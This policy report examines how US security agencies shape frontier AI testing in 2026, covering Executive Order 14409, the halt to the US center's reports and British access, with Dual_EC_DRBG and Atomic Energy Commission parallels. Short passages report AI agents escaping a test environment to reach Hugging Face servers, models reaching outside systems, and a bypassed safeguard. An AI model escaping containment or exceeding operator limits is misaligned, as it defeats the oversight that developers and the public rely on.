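A private firm that tests models for their developers has a reason to be lenient, because its clients can go elsewhere. No AI company can cut the UK institute's budget. Defenders of security funding can fairly argue that this independence is worth some pressure from the state, because testers most need to be independent of developers. Money for security also seems easier to get than money for oversight as such. The UK institute got its extra £120 million in a package for protecting the country from cyber and biological threats, alongside £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield".

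Public funding doesn't always replace company funding. The same package set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the Treasury and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to judge those companies' models, so the conflict of interest is smaller than it would be at the UK institute. But if the lab found that one of their products had made an attack easier, it would have to announce this while relying on them for up to two-thirds of its resources. Even a tester with a large budget depends on companies to volunteer their models.

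A long-term core budget voted by a legislature would protect testers from both sides better than grants or contracts. The House science committee took a step towards one in June 2026, when it unanimously approved a bill to write the US center into law, with $20 million a year for six years. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the center needed. The bill would only authorise the spending, so the center would still have to request the money and Congress would have to vote it each year.

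## Secret testing and control over access to models

Control over testing and access is the power to decide who may test a model, what they measure and who may read the results. An agency that controls a test can keep the score from the public on its own by classifying it, whereas an adviser's proposal has no effect until someone accepts it.

An agency can hold only part of the power to test models secretly and control access to them. It might write the test and let a civilian body publish the scores, or leave the testing to others and choose which companies get a new model early. Since June 2026, American national security institutions have held most of this power for one kind of risk, cyberattacks, under two presidential directives. The texts of the directives are largely public, so the terms of this arrangement are easier to document than those of a board seat or a loan of staff.

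### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up a testing process: the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had to consult others, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. NIST therefore had only a consultative role in a kind of testing that its own center was already doing. The order does not mention the center or end its agreements with companies.

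The officials' main task was to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting White House, CISA and Pentagon officials, but the phrase is ambiguous. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, take it to mean that the director decides which individual models count as covered. It could also mean that the director sets the threshold. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd thought the director could also decide when developers and researchers may see the assessments (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On all of these readings, the head of an intelligence agency makes the decision, with advice from civilian bodies.

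The officials also had to design a voluntary framework for companies. Under it, a company can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. In the text, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, which would normally come before the public release. News reports often describe them instead as a period before public release.

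An earlier plan allowed 90 days. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because AI companies could now take part without delaying their releases. On this point, the order seems to reflect the companies' wish for speed more than the testers' need for time.

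Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. A company can therefore refuse to take part, or release a model that the testers think dangerous, without breaking the order. But the clause limits only section 3, and the government can use other laws to stop a release.

The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model would not count as covered for being able to help someone make a pathogen. Rosen and O'Brien also point out that independent testers have no apparent role, and they urge the NSA to include models that companies use only internally. The order comes with no new money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which lists the NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark and the Treasury for the framework. CISA is poorly placed to balance the NSA,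 since the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

### Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which mainly concerns how security agencies buy and use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists 15 officials as recipients, but not the commerce secretary, who is responsible for NIST. The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25, in which President Biden had made the US center the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing. The center had set up its TRAINS taskforce to help carry out Biden's memorandum. The new memorandum doesn't abolish the center or the taskforce, but it mentions neither, and they have lost the presidential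 directive behind their work.

Under the memorandum, the NSA director and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. Two White House officials review the methods before publication, and the agencies may keep some of them secret. A classified annex, due in early September, covers sensitive matters that the public text leaves out.

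The benchmark in the executive order measures what damage a model could help someone do, while the methods in the memorandum test whether military and intelligence staff can rely on a model. The NSA now has a leading role in both. The memorandum also requires agencies to make the best models available to security staff "without delay". In May, the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight AI companies' systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

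The Pentagon is therefore a buyer that might gain from lenient testing, though it would also suffer if a product failed on its own networks. Early access might also help the NSA with espionage if a model is good at breaking into computers. The order makes the government's access subject to "use" requirements, which might forbid this, but outsiders cannot check because the White House has not published the framework where those requirements belong.

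Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no company should be able to disable or alter a system the military depends on. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) links the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so the government could keep testing a company's models after it had stopped buying most of them. Still, a company deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing knows that the Pentagon, which wants to test it, is also a customer that could end its contracts.

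### One model's path through the process

A hypothetical company plans to give its new model, Heron, to 40 trusted partners on 1 October and to the public in November. If the company takes part in every stage, events might run as follows.

| Stage | What happens to Heron | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The company asks whether Heron might be covered. | The text of the order, but not the inquiry |
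| Benchmark | Government testers measure its cyber ability. | Neither the questions nor the scores |
| Designation | The NSA director decides that Heron crosses the threshold. | Neither the threshold nor the decision |
| Access, from 1 September | The government can examine Heron for up to 30 days. | The time limit, but not the terms of use |
| Early release, 1 October | Partners chosen by the company and the government get Heron. | Neither the government's criteria nor, usually, the partners' names |
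| Public release, November | The company releases Heron without needing a licence. | The model, and whatever the company writes about its tests |

The order leaves some of this timetable open. For example, the agencies have to run Heron to benchmark it, but it is unclear whether that testing would count towards the 30 days.

Suppose government testers find that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. They can tell the company, which may strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or do nothing. If the company releases the model, the public may see the company's own account of its safety but not the test results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model passed the tests, did badly and was released anyway, or was never tested because its maker didn't take part.

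### The halt to the US center's reports

On 9 June, a week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the US center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then but had not published most of them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

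The only reported reasons come from unnamed sources, who told the Journal that the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman replied that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which does not explain the halt. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, so rivalry between offices may also have contributed.

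Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose the classified benchmark. He asked the White House to let the center work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". His best example was the center's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The center's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. Withholding such reports protects no American company's secrets, although an attacker might learn something from them.

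This is the clearest case so far of a national security institution influencing an oversight body. The center stopped issuing reports because the National Cyber Director's office, which coordinates security policy from the White House, told it to. The details come from unnamed sources, but later events support them. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Nothing on record shows that the NSA asked for the halt.

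The center had not resumed its reports on American frontier models by early December, though it did publish its GLM-5.2 assessment and its draft on uplift. NIST also unveiled a separate platform in July that grades models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). None of these made public the results of the center's pre-release tests of American models.

### The order restricting Anthropic's models

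On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued an order on foreign access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. The order led Anthropic to cut off every customer. According to Global Government Forum, the administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get hold of the models.

The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes and used an export-control power that no one had applied to an AI model before, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, later sued the government over its AI rules, so this is one side's account.

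By Anthropic's account, officials believed that users could bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding software flaws for attackers. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. A published evaluation might have shown who was right, but the federal body that used to publish such evaluations had just been told to stop.

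The government restored access in stages. It first restored Mythos 5 to "trusted partners", whom agencies selected by unpublished criteria, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. There is no public record that the NSA or the Pentagon asked for the restrictions, but the restrictions show that section 3(c) gives a company little protection against being made to withdraw a model.

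In the following weeks the government gained more say over who could use new models. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early users (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

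The companies may have gone along with this because they feared another shutdown. They may also have wanted help deciding whom to trust with a tool for finding security flaws. Anthropic had limited an earlier version of Mythos to selected organisations before the June order, which fits the second explanation.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not disclose its contents. The executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported a White House official as saying that the framework's unclassified status did not oblige anyone to "broadcast" the contents "to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

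Officials briefed a group of companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found no plan to publish the document and no clear answer on whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The answer matters to the UK institute, especially after a request to withhold models from British testers.

People in the industry expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. But a company that has not seen it cannot make an informed decision about joining. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics also feared the government was quietly choosing who would get a head start. Outsiders cannot be sure which models the framework covers. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model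 release* (2026) describes it as applying to models whose code stays private, while Axios' sources said that open-source models came up at the August briefing.

The order provides early access only to models above the threshold, but the NSA's ambitions seem wider. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models and did not name the companies taking part. However, the agency may need to examine many models to learn which ones cross the threshold, so the remark does not prove that it wants a broader mandate.

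On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the rules on access, but not the classified benchmark and threshold. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked for its release that month.

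The lawsuit produced 132 pages within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. On 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House does not appear to have released the framework since.

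### The September accord and its task force

On 29 September the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
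- a team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers some dangers that the June order leaves out. Its controls extend to biological and chemical threats, and companies should ensure that their models do not break into computer systems on their own. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached outside systems during testing. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

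The government's Super Intelligence Force met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its own auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

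The task force gives security officials a role in a wider set of safety questions. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, became the Pentagon's head of research and engineering in 2025. So far these officials have set deadlines for the companies, and there is no sign that they have changed any test result. Under the accord, the auditors report to each company's board, not to the task force.

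The accord did not reopen the government's testing to the public. As Mascellino describes the four commitments, none requires a company to publish an audit.

### The arguments over secrecy

The White House says some parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend. A good set of cyber tasks could show attackers which methods work against well-defended networks, and might expose software flaws that only the NSA knows about. Developers could also train their models on published questions, so later scores would partly measure memorization.

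A published threshold would create a similar problem, because a company could adjust a model to score just below it. Publishing test results can also be dangerous. If testers reported that one model was unusually good at attacking power stations, criminals and foreign spies would know which model to steal or which safeguards to defeat. Companies might also stop volunteering unreleased models if they expected the weaknesses to be made public.

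However, secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Suppose the benchmark had 50 tasks and the threshold was 25 successes. A model with a true success rate of 45% should fall below the threshold, but by luck it would reach 25 successes in more than one test out of four. Anyone who knew the number of tasks could work this out and ask for a longer test. The NSA's statisticians could too, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

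Independent researchers also lose a baseline when government test results are secret. A university that finds a model is poor at hacking could otherwise compare its result with the government's score to check its own test. Budd made the related argument that open findings help the whole research field. Rosen and O'Brien's review suggests letting qualified outside evaluators test models too, because government testers may not keep up with the number of new releases.

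A serious incident in July supports the case for some openness. AI models under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and gained access to servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' activity. Within about six weeks, outsiders could compare the company's account with an independent one. In its complaint, Protect Democracy contrasts this with the government's process, in which researchers cannot find out whether the tests cover such behaviour. The comparison is imperfect, since an account of a past incident usually reveals less than a list of attacks that still work.

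Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies took part, what criteria applied or who got early access. The Next Web argued that the classified benchmark and the preview period together amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. This overstates the order, which lets a company refuse, but the June restrictions on Anthropic make refusal look riskier.

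The security arguments for secrecy are strong for test questions and the exact threshold, but much weaker for the framework, which contains rules that dozens of company employees have probably seen by now. There may be better reasons to withhold part of it. For example, spies could use a list of trusted partners to choose which companies to break into for an early copy of a model. That would justify removing the names, but not withholding the whole document.

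### What testers could publish safely

Most of the disagreement is about documents that mix harmless and dangerous details. Testers could separate the two and release some of the material later.

| Information | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, including terms of use and criteria for choosing partners | Now | It is unclassified, and the companies taking part have already learned its terms. |
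| Which models the government tested, for how long and for which risks | When the model becomes public | Attackers would gain little from it. |
| The number and general type of tasks, with the margin of error | When the model becomes public | Outsiders could judge the test without seeing the questions. |
| A broad result compared with an older public model | When the model becomes public, or after repairs | Researchers would have a baseline. |
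| Weaknesses in safeguards | After the company has fixed them | Early publication would help attackers. |
| Trusted partners | Numbers and industries only | Names could become a list of targets. |
| Test questions, working attacks and weapons instructions | Not while they remain useful to an attacker | They would help someone cause harm directly. |

In late 2024, the US center and the UK institute published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with results for biology, cyberattacks and software development. They compared each model with earlier ones and left out the most sensitive material.

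Publishing test findings requires more caution when anyone can download the model. A company can repair the safeguards on a model it hosts before testers publicly describe a weakness, but it cannot recall copies that people already have. Testers of downloadable models could warn businesses about security flaws, as the center did with DeepSeek, and leave out any finding that would mainly help someone choose a model for an attack.

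## Independence of the oversight bodies

An oversight body can be free in some ways and not in others, so it helps to break independence into four parts:

- Legal: who can give the body orders, dismiss its head or close it?
- Financial: who can cut its income, and how soon?
- Technical: does it have its own staff and tests, and can it get the models it wants to examine?
- Editorial: can it publish a finding that someone powerful dislikes?

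An oversight body that becomes more independent of companies can become more dependent on security agencies. The US center, for example, needs tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, which it can get from government laboratories or from a company. In October 2026 Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first from its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale sells training data to AI developers, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Using a benchmark from a government weapons laboratory would avoid those ties to the AI industry but make the center rely on the security agencies.

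An oversight body can also lose its independence from government and industry at the same time. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that the June 2026 order strengthened both the intelligence agencies and a handful of powerful companies.

### Britain, the United States and France

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which the government launched on 31 January 2025, gives security officials a larger formal role than either of the other two oversight bodies. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads it jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, according to the national measurement laboratory (LNE, 2025).

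Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) explains that INESIA's mission is to bring together existing bodies. Its four members are LNE; Inria, a computer science research institute; PEReN, a team of data specialists who help regulators; and ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which is part of the defence and security secretariat.

The scores below are rough judgements of each body's distance from national security institutions.

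| Part | UK institute | US center | INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Low: ministers can direct, move or close it. | Low: it has no statute, and a White House office has asked it to report there. | Low: the defence and security secretariat jointly leads it. |
| Financial | High: it has a civilian budget with plans to 2030. | Medium: its budget is civilian, but it is small and relies on borrowed staff. | Medium: its members are mostly civilian, but a security secretariat helps to steer their joint work. |
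| Technical | Medium: it has over 100 technical staff, but Washington can interrupt its access to models. | Low: it has few staff and needs other agencies for secret subjects. | Medium: three of its four members are civilian bodies. |
| Editorial | Medium: it publishes regularly, but ministers could stop it. | Low: a White House security office halted its public reports. | Too early to score |

The British institute is freer in practice than its legal position suggests. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, cites results that the institute published in May. They show that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had been doubling about every five months since late 2024. The statement also lists the institute among the organisations that reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended.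 The institute's willingness to report an incident of its own is a good sign of editorial freedom, though ministers could withdraw that freedom.

Its leaders are also close to the government. The prime minister, the AI minister and the Cabinet Office jointly announced Jade Leung's appointment as vice-chair.

The US center scores lowest on technical independence because of classified subjects. For unclassified subjects, its parent agency, NIST, has more resources of its own. Kelley reported, for example, that NIST's new evaluation platform has exclusive data for testing models.

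LNE, a member of INESIA, says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations over more than 15 years, on systems that process language and images or control robots. Most of these systems must have been far simpler than today's frontier models. Inria, another member, has started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI safety and reliability, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026).

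ANSSI has also sought a contractor to give a second opinion on how it plans to evaluate AI systems, as La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported. This is a sensible precaution, but the contractor would be working for the agency whose method it was checking. There is little evidence about INESIA's freedom to publish, because its first output appeared only on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026).

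The scores would be different if they measured independence from AI companies. All three bodies would score well on funding, because no developer can cut their budgets, but badly on access, because they need developers to hand over unreleased models.

### A weak generator in a NIST standard

NIST has already had one serious failure of independence from the NSA, over a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption software uses random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys and read the messages.

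The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. In each round, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number, r, and outputs most of the result. It also multiplies P by r and uses that result to make the next secret number.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. They can multiply the output, rQ, by d to get rP, because d × rQ = r × dQ = rP. With rP, they can find the next secret and predict everything that follows. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

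The NSA supplied the points. It could have derived Q by a public method, so that nobody could plausibly know d. A contractor working on the standard told a NIST cryptographer in a 2004 email, which NIST later released, that the NSA had rejected this idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. NIST still published the generator in 2006, as one of four in a new standard.

Outside experts warned about the generator early. In 2006 cryptographers found that its output was slightly biased, which was a reason to avoid it even if nobody knew d. At a conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed how someone who knew d could predict the output, but they did not accuse the NSA of knowing it. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances, noting that it was also about a thousand times slower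 than the alternatives.

NIST kept it in the standard. Users could generate their own points, but a product needed the NSA's points to pass the government's certification.

In September 2013 the New York Times, drawing on documents Edward Snowden leaked, reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised people to stop using the generator within days. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a widely used software library. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. Nobody has published the NSA's value of d, so the proof is incomplete, but the case is very strong. In 2015 the NSA's former research director called the agency's failure to drop support for the generator after 2007 "regrettable".

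NIST then asked its outside advisory committee to review how it makes cryptographic standards. The committee brought in seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and reported in July 2014. It concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA, and recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and open its process to more outside experts. The committee said NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess and reject it.

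NIST removed the generator from the standard in 2015 and published new rules for developing cryptographic standards the following year. It chose its next major encryption standards, which resist attack by quantum computers, through an open international competition. NIST had run competitions before, so this safer method was already available when it adopted the generator. Federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, with good reason, since the NSA has some of the best cryptographers in the world.

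NIST was a civilian agency with its own budget, and it published the standard under its own name. But it had too few technical experts willing and able to contradict the NSA, which undermined its independence in every other respect. The US center is part of NIST and also borrows expertise from the NSA.

People outside government cannot check the NSA's current work on AI testing as they could check the random number generator in 2007. Shumow and Ferguson could find the flaw in that generator because NIST had published its full design, whereas the AI benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified. There is no evidence that the NSA has tampered with the benchmark, and the agency would gain less from a biased benchmark than it did from a breakable generator. However, an honest mistake in the benchmark would be as hard for outsiders to find as deliberate tampering.

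The damage also spread beyond the NSA's targets, because others can exploit a weakness that an agency creates for its own use. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. An intruder had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of the generator with a different one, and could probably read traffic that customers thought was private.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

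By law, the US Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme, so it made nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations and also made the commission responsible for encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from its hazards.

The conflict appeared almost immediately. In 1956 a group of power companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's panel of safety experts wrote that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld the panel's letter and approved construction that August. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the panel by law and requiring it to publish its reports. The reactor opened, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted without harming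 the public.

The US Atomic Energy Commission separated its regulatory staff from its development staff in 1961, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. Its development side also controlled much of the safety research. Around the end of 1970, engineers in Idaho ran small-scale tests of the emergency cooling meant to stop a reactor's core from melting. In several tests, the water escaped through the simulated pipe break before it reached the core. The commission issued interim cooling rules in 1971 and opened hearings on them in January 1972, where scientists from its own laboratories testified that the rules might not be strict enough. The commission tightened the rules in December 1973.

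By 1974, few people in Congress trusted the Atomic Energy Commission to judge the industry it was promoting. The oil crisis had also given Congress a reason to want a new energy research agency. That October, Congress abolished the commission and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split helped less than its supporters had hoped, at least at first. Many staff moved to the new regulator and took their habits with them. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced how the regulator worked. Reorganizing an agency does not quickly change how its staff think, so there is reason to be cautious about how much a new name or parent department can change an AI testing body.

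Congress also left the weapons plants, the part of the old commission's work with the strongest claim to secrecy, out of the reform. The research agency, and then the Department of Energy, continued to run the plants and regulate most of their nuclear safety. The plants got independent oversight last and in a weaker form, from an outside safety board that Congress created in 1988 and that can only make recommendations.

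The Pentagon is now in a similar position with AI. It wants frontier models quickly for its own use, and it oversees the NSA, which judges how dangerous the models' cyber abilities are. But the resemblance is partial, because the Pentagon doesn't license models and has no duty to help AI companies sell them to the public.

### Seventeen days without new models

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also halted the US center's public reports. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

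Anthropic had already withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute, and said that only a set of American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was one of two times within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The second was that the developers were American and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The first reason is respectable, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could do damage if it leaked. The second doesn't fit the record, because the two countries' institutes published joint tests of new American models in late 2024, so the policy must be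 more recent or less general than the official implied.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the British Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Neither government explained the reversal.

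Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The companies may have received the request earlier and restored access later, and the institute already lacked access to Mythos 5.1. The institute could presumably have tested the public versions of models already on sale, like any other customer. But it could not have warned a company before release, and it probably would not have had the versions with reduced safeguards that show a model's full abilities.

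A foreign security office could stop part of the UK institute's work with a request to two companies, and the request did not need legal force. The institute depended on the companies' goodwill, and the companies had strong reasons to keep the goodwill of the Trump administration, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The institute's formal independence did not change, and nobody gave it an order, cut its budget or censored a report.

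The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It lists the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

A legal power to require early access to models would give companies a stronger reason to provide it, but would not guarantee that the institute could test them. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, so a company that refused would risk losing that market. But most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British courts. If the US government turned its request into an order, as it did with its export controls in June, an American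 company would have to break one country's law or stay out of Britain.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access. It could help British testing firms grow and research ways to verify what developers say about their systems. This would protect it from a repeat of what happened in September, but it would also move effort away from the one point at which a tester can warn a company before the public gets a model.

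### Setting a standard and judging against it

In its review of Executive Order 14409, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, reads the order as having the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. The federation criticizes this as a "concentration of authority with no outside validation" and argues that no outside party with the right expertise could catch an error.

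An office that both sets a safety threshold and judges models against it has little reason to look for faults in the threshold. Suppose the NSA sets the threshold too high, and a model just below it turns out to be good at hacking into hospital systems. A separate judge could say that the threshold was wrong. If the NSA were also the judge, it could avoid admitting its mistake by interpreting the next borderline result more strictly without telling anyone.

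Many ordinary regulators both set and enforce rules, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. The 1974 reform separated promoting nuclear power from regulating it, so it does not support a ban on every double role. The commission's double role is tolerable because its main rules are public and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA's benchmark and threshold are secret, so a second reviewer is more valuable there.

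CNAS (2026), the defence think tank, made nearly the opposite complaint about the order. It called the officials responsible for testing a "three-headed hydra" because the order divides the work between three departments. Both complaints can be right, since the head of one agency still makes the key decision at the end.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofits that do long-term work for a government sponsor. The federation's candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four already have secure buildings and cleared staff, which would limit the cost and delay of adding another step.

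An assessor would sit between the developer and the deciding agencies, which would still make the final decision. This arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud computing services. Under FedRAMP, the cloud company usually hires its own assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to please the company. The federation's version avoids this because the centers do not rely on developers for money and their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work.

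The federation concludes that the centers have no stake in whether a particular model counts as covered. Developers' money gives them no such stake, but all four centers depend on defence contracts. The Pentagon sponsors them all, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their sponsor does have a stake, because a low threshold would give the government early access to more models, which an agency might want. A center that hopes to renew its agreement might hesitate to call that threshold too low.

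How much an assessor's lack of independence matters depends on the kind of error. If a benchmark has too few tasks, or a faulty scoring program marks failures as successes, a Pentagon-funded statistician would probably notice and would have no reason to keep quiet, because the agency would want to know. Such assessors would be a much less reliable check on a bias that suited their sponsor. The flaw in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator was of this second kind, and people at Microsoft and in universities exposed it.

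The proposal is therefore worth adopting with changes. The most obvious change is to leave out the center that the NSA sponsors. It would also help if a civilian department chose and paid the assessors. This would not require a new institution, since NIST already sponsors a cybersecurity research center, run by MITRE. MITRE would still earn much of its income from defence, but the agency under review would no longer be the customer for the review. The assessors could also send their findings to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material and do not depend on contracts.

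The federation's second proposal for the order raises fewer problems. After consulting the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get new models early. The criteria would describe what an organisation does, such as running a power grid. This way, a civilian agency would set the standard in public, and the officials who choose the partners would have to apply it.

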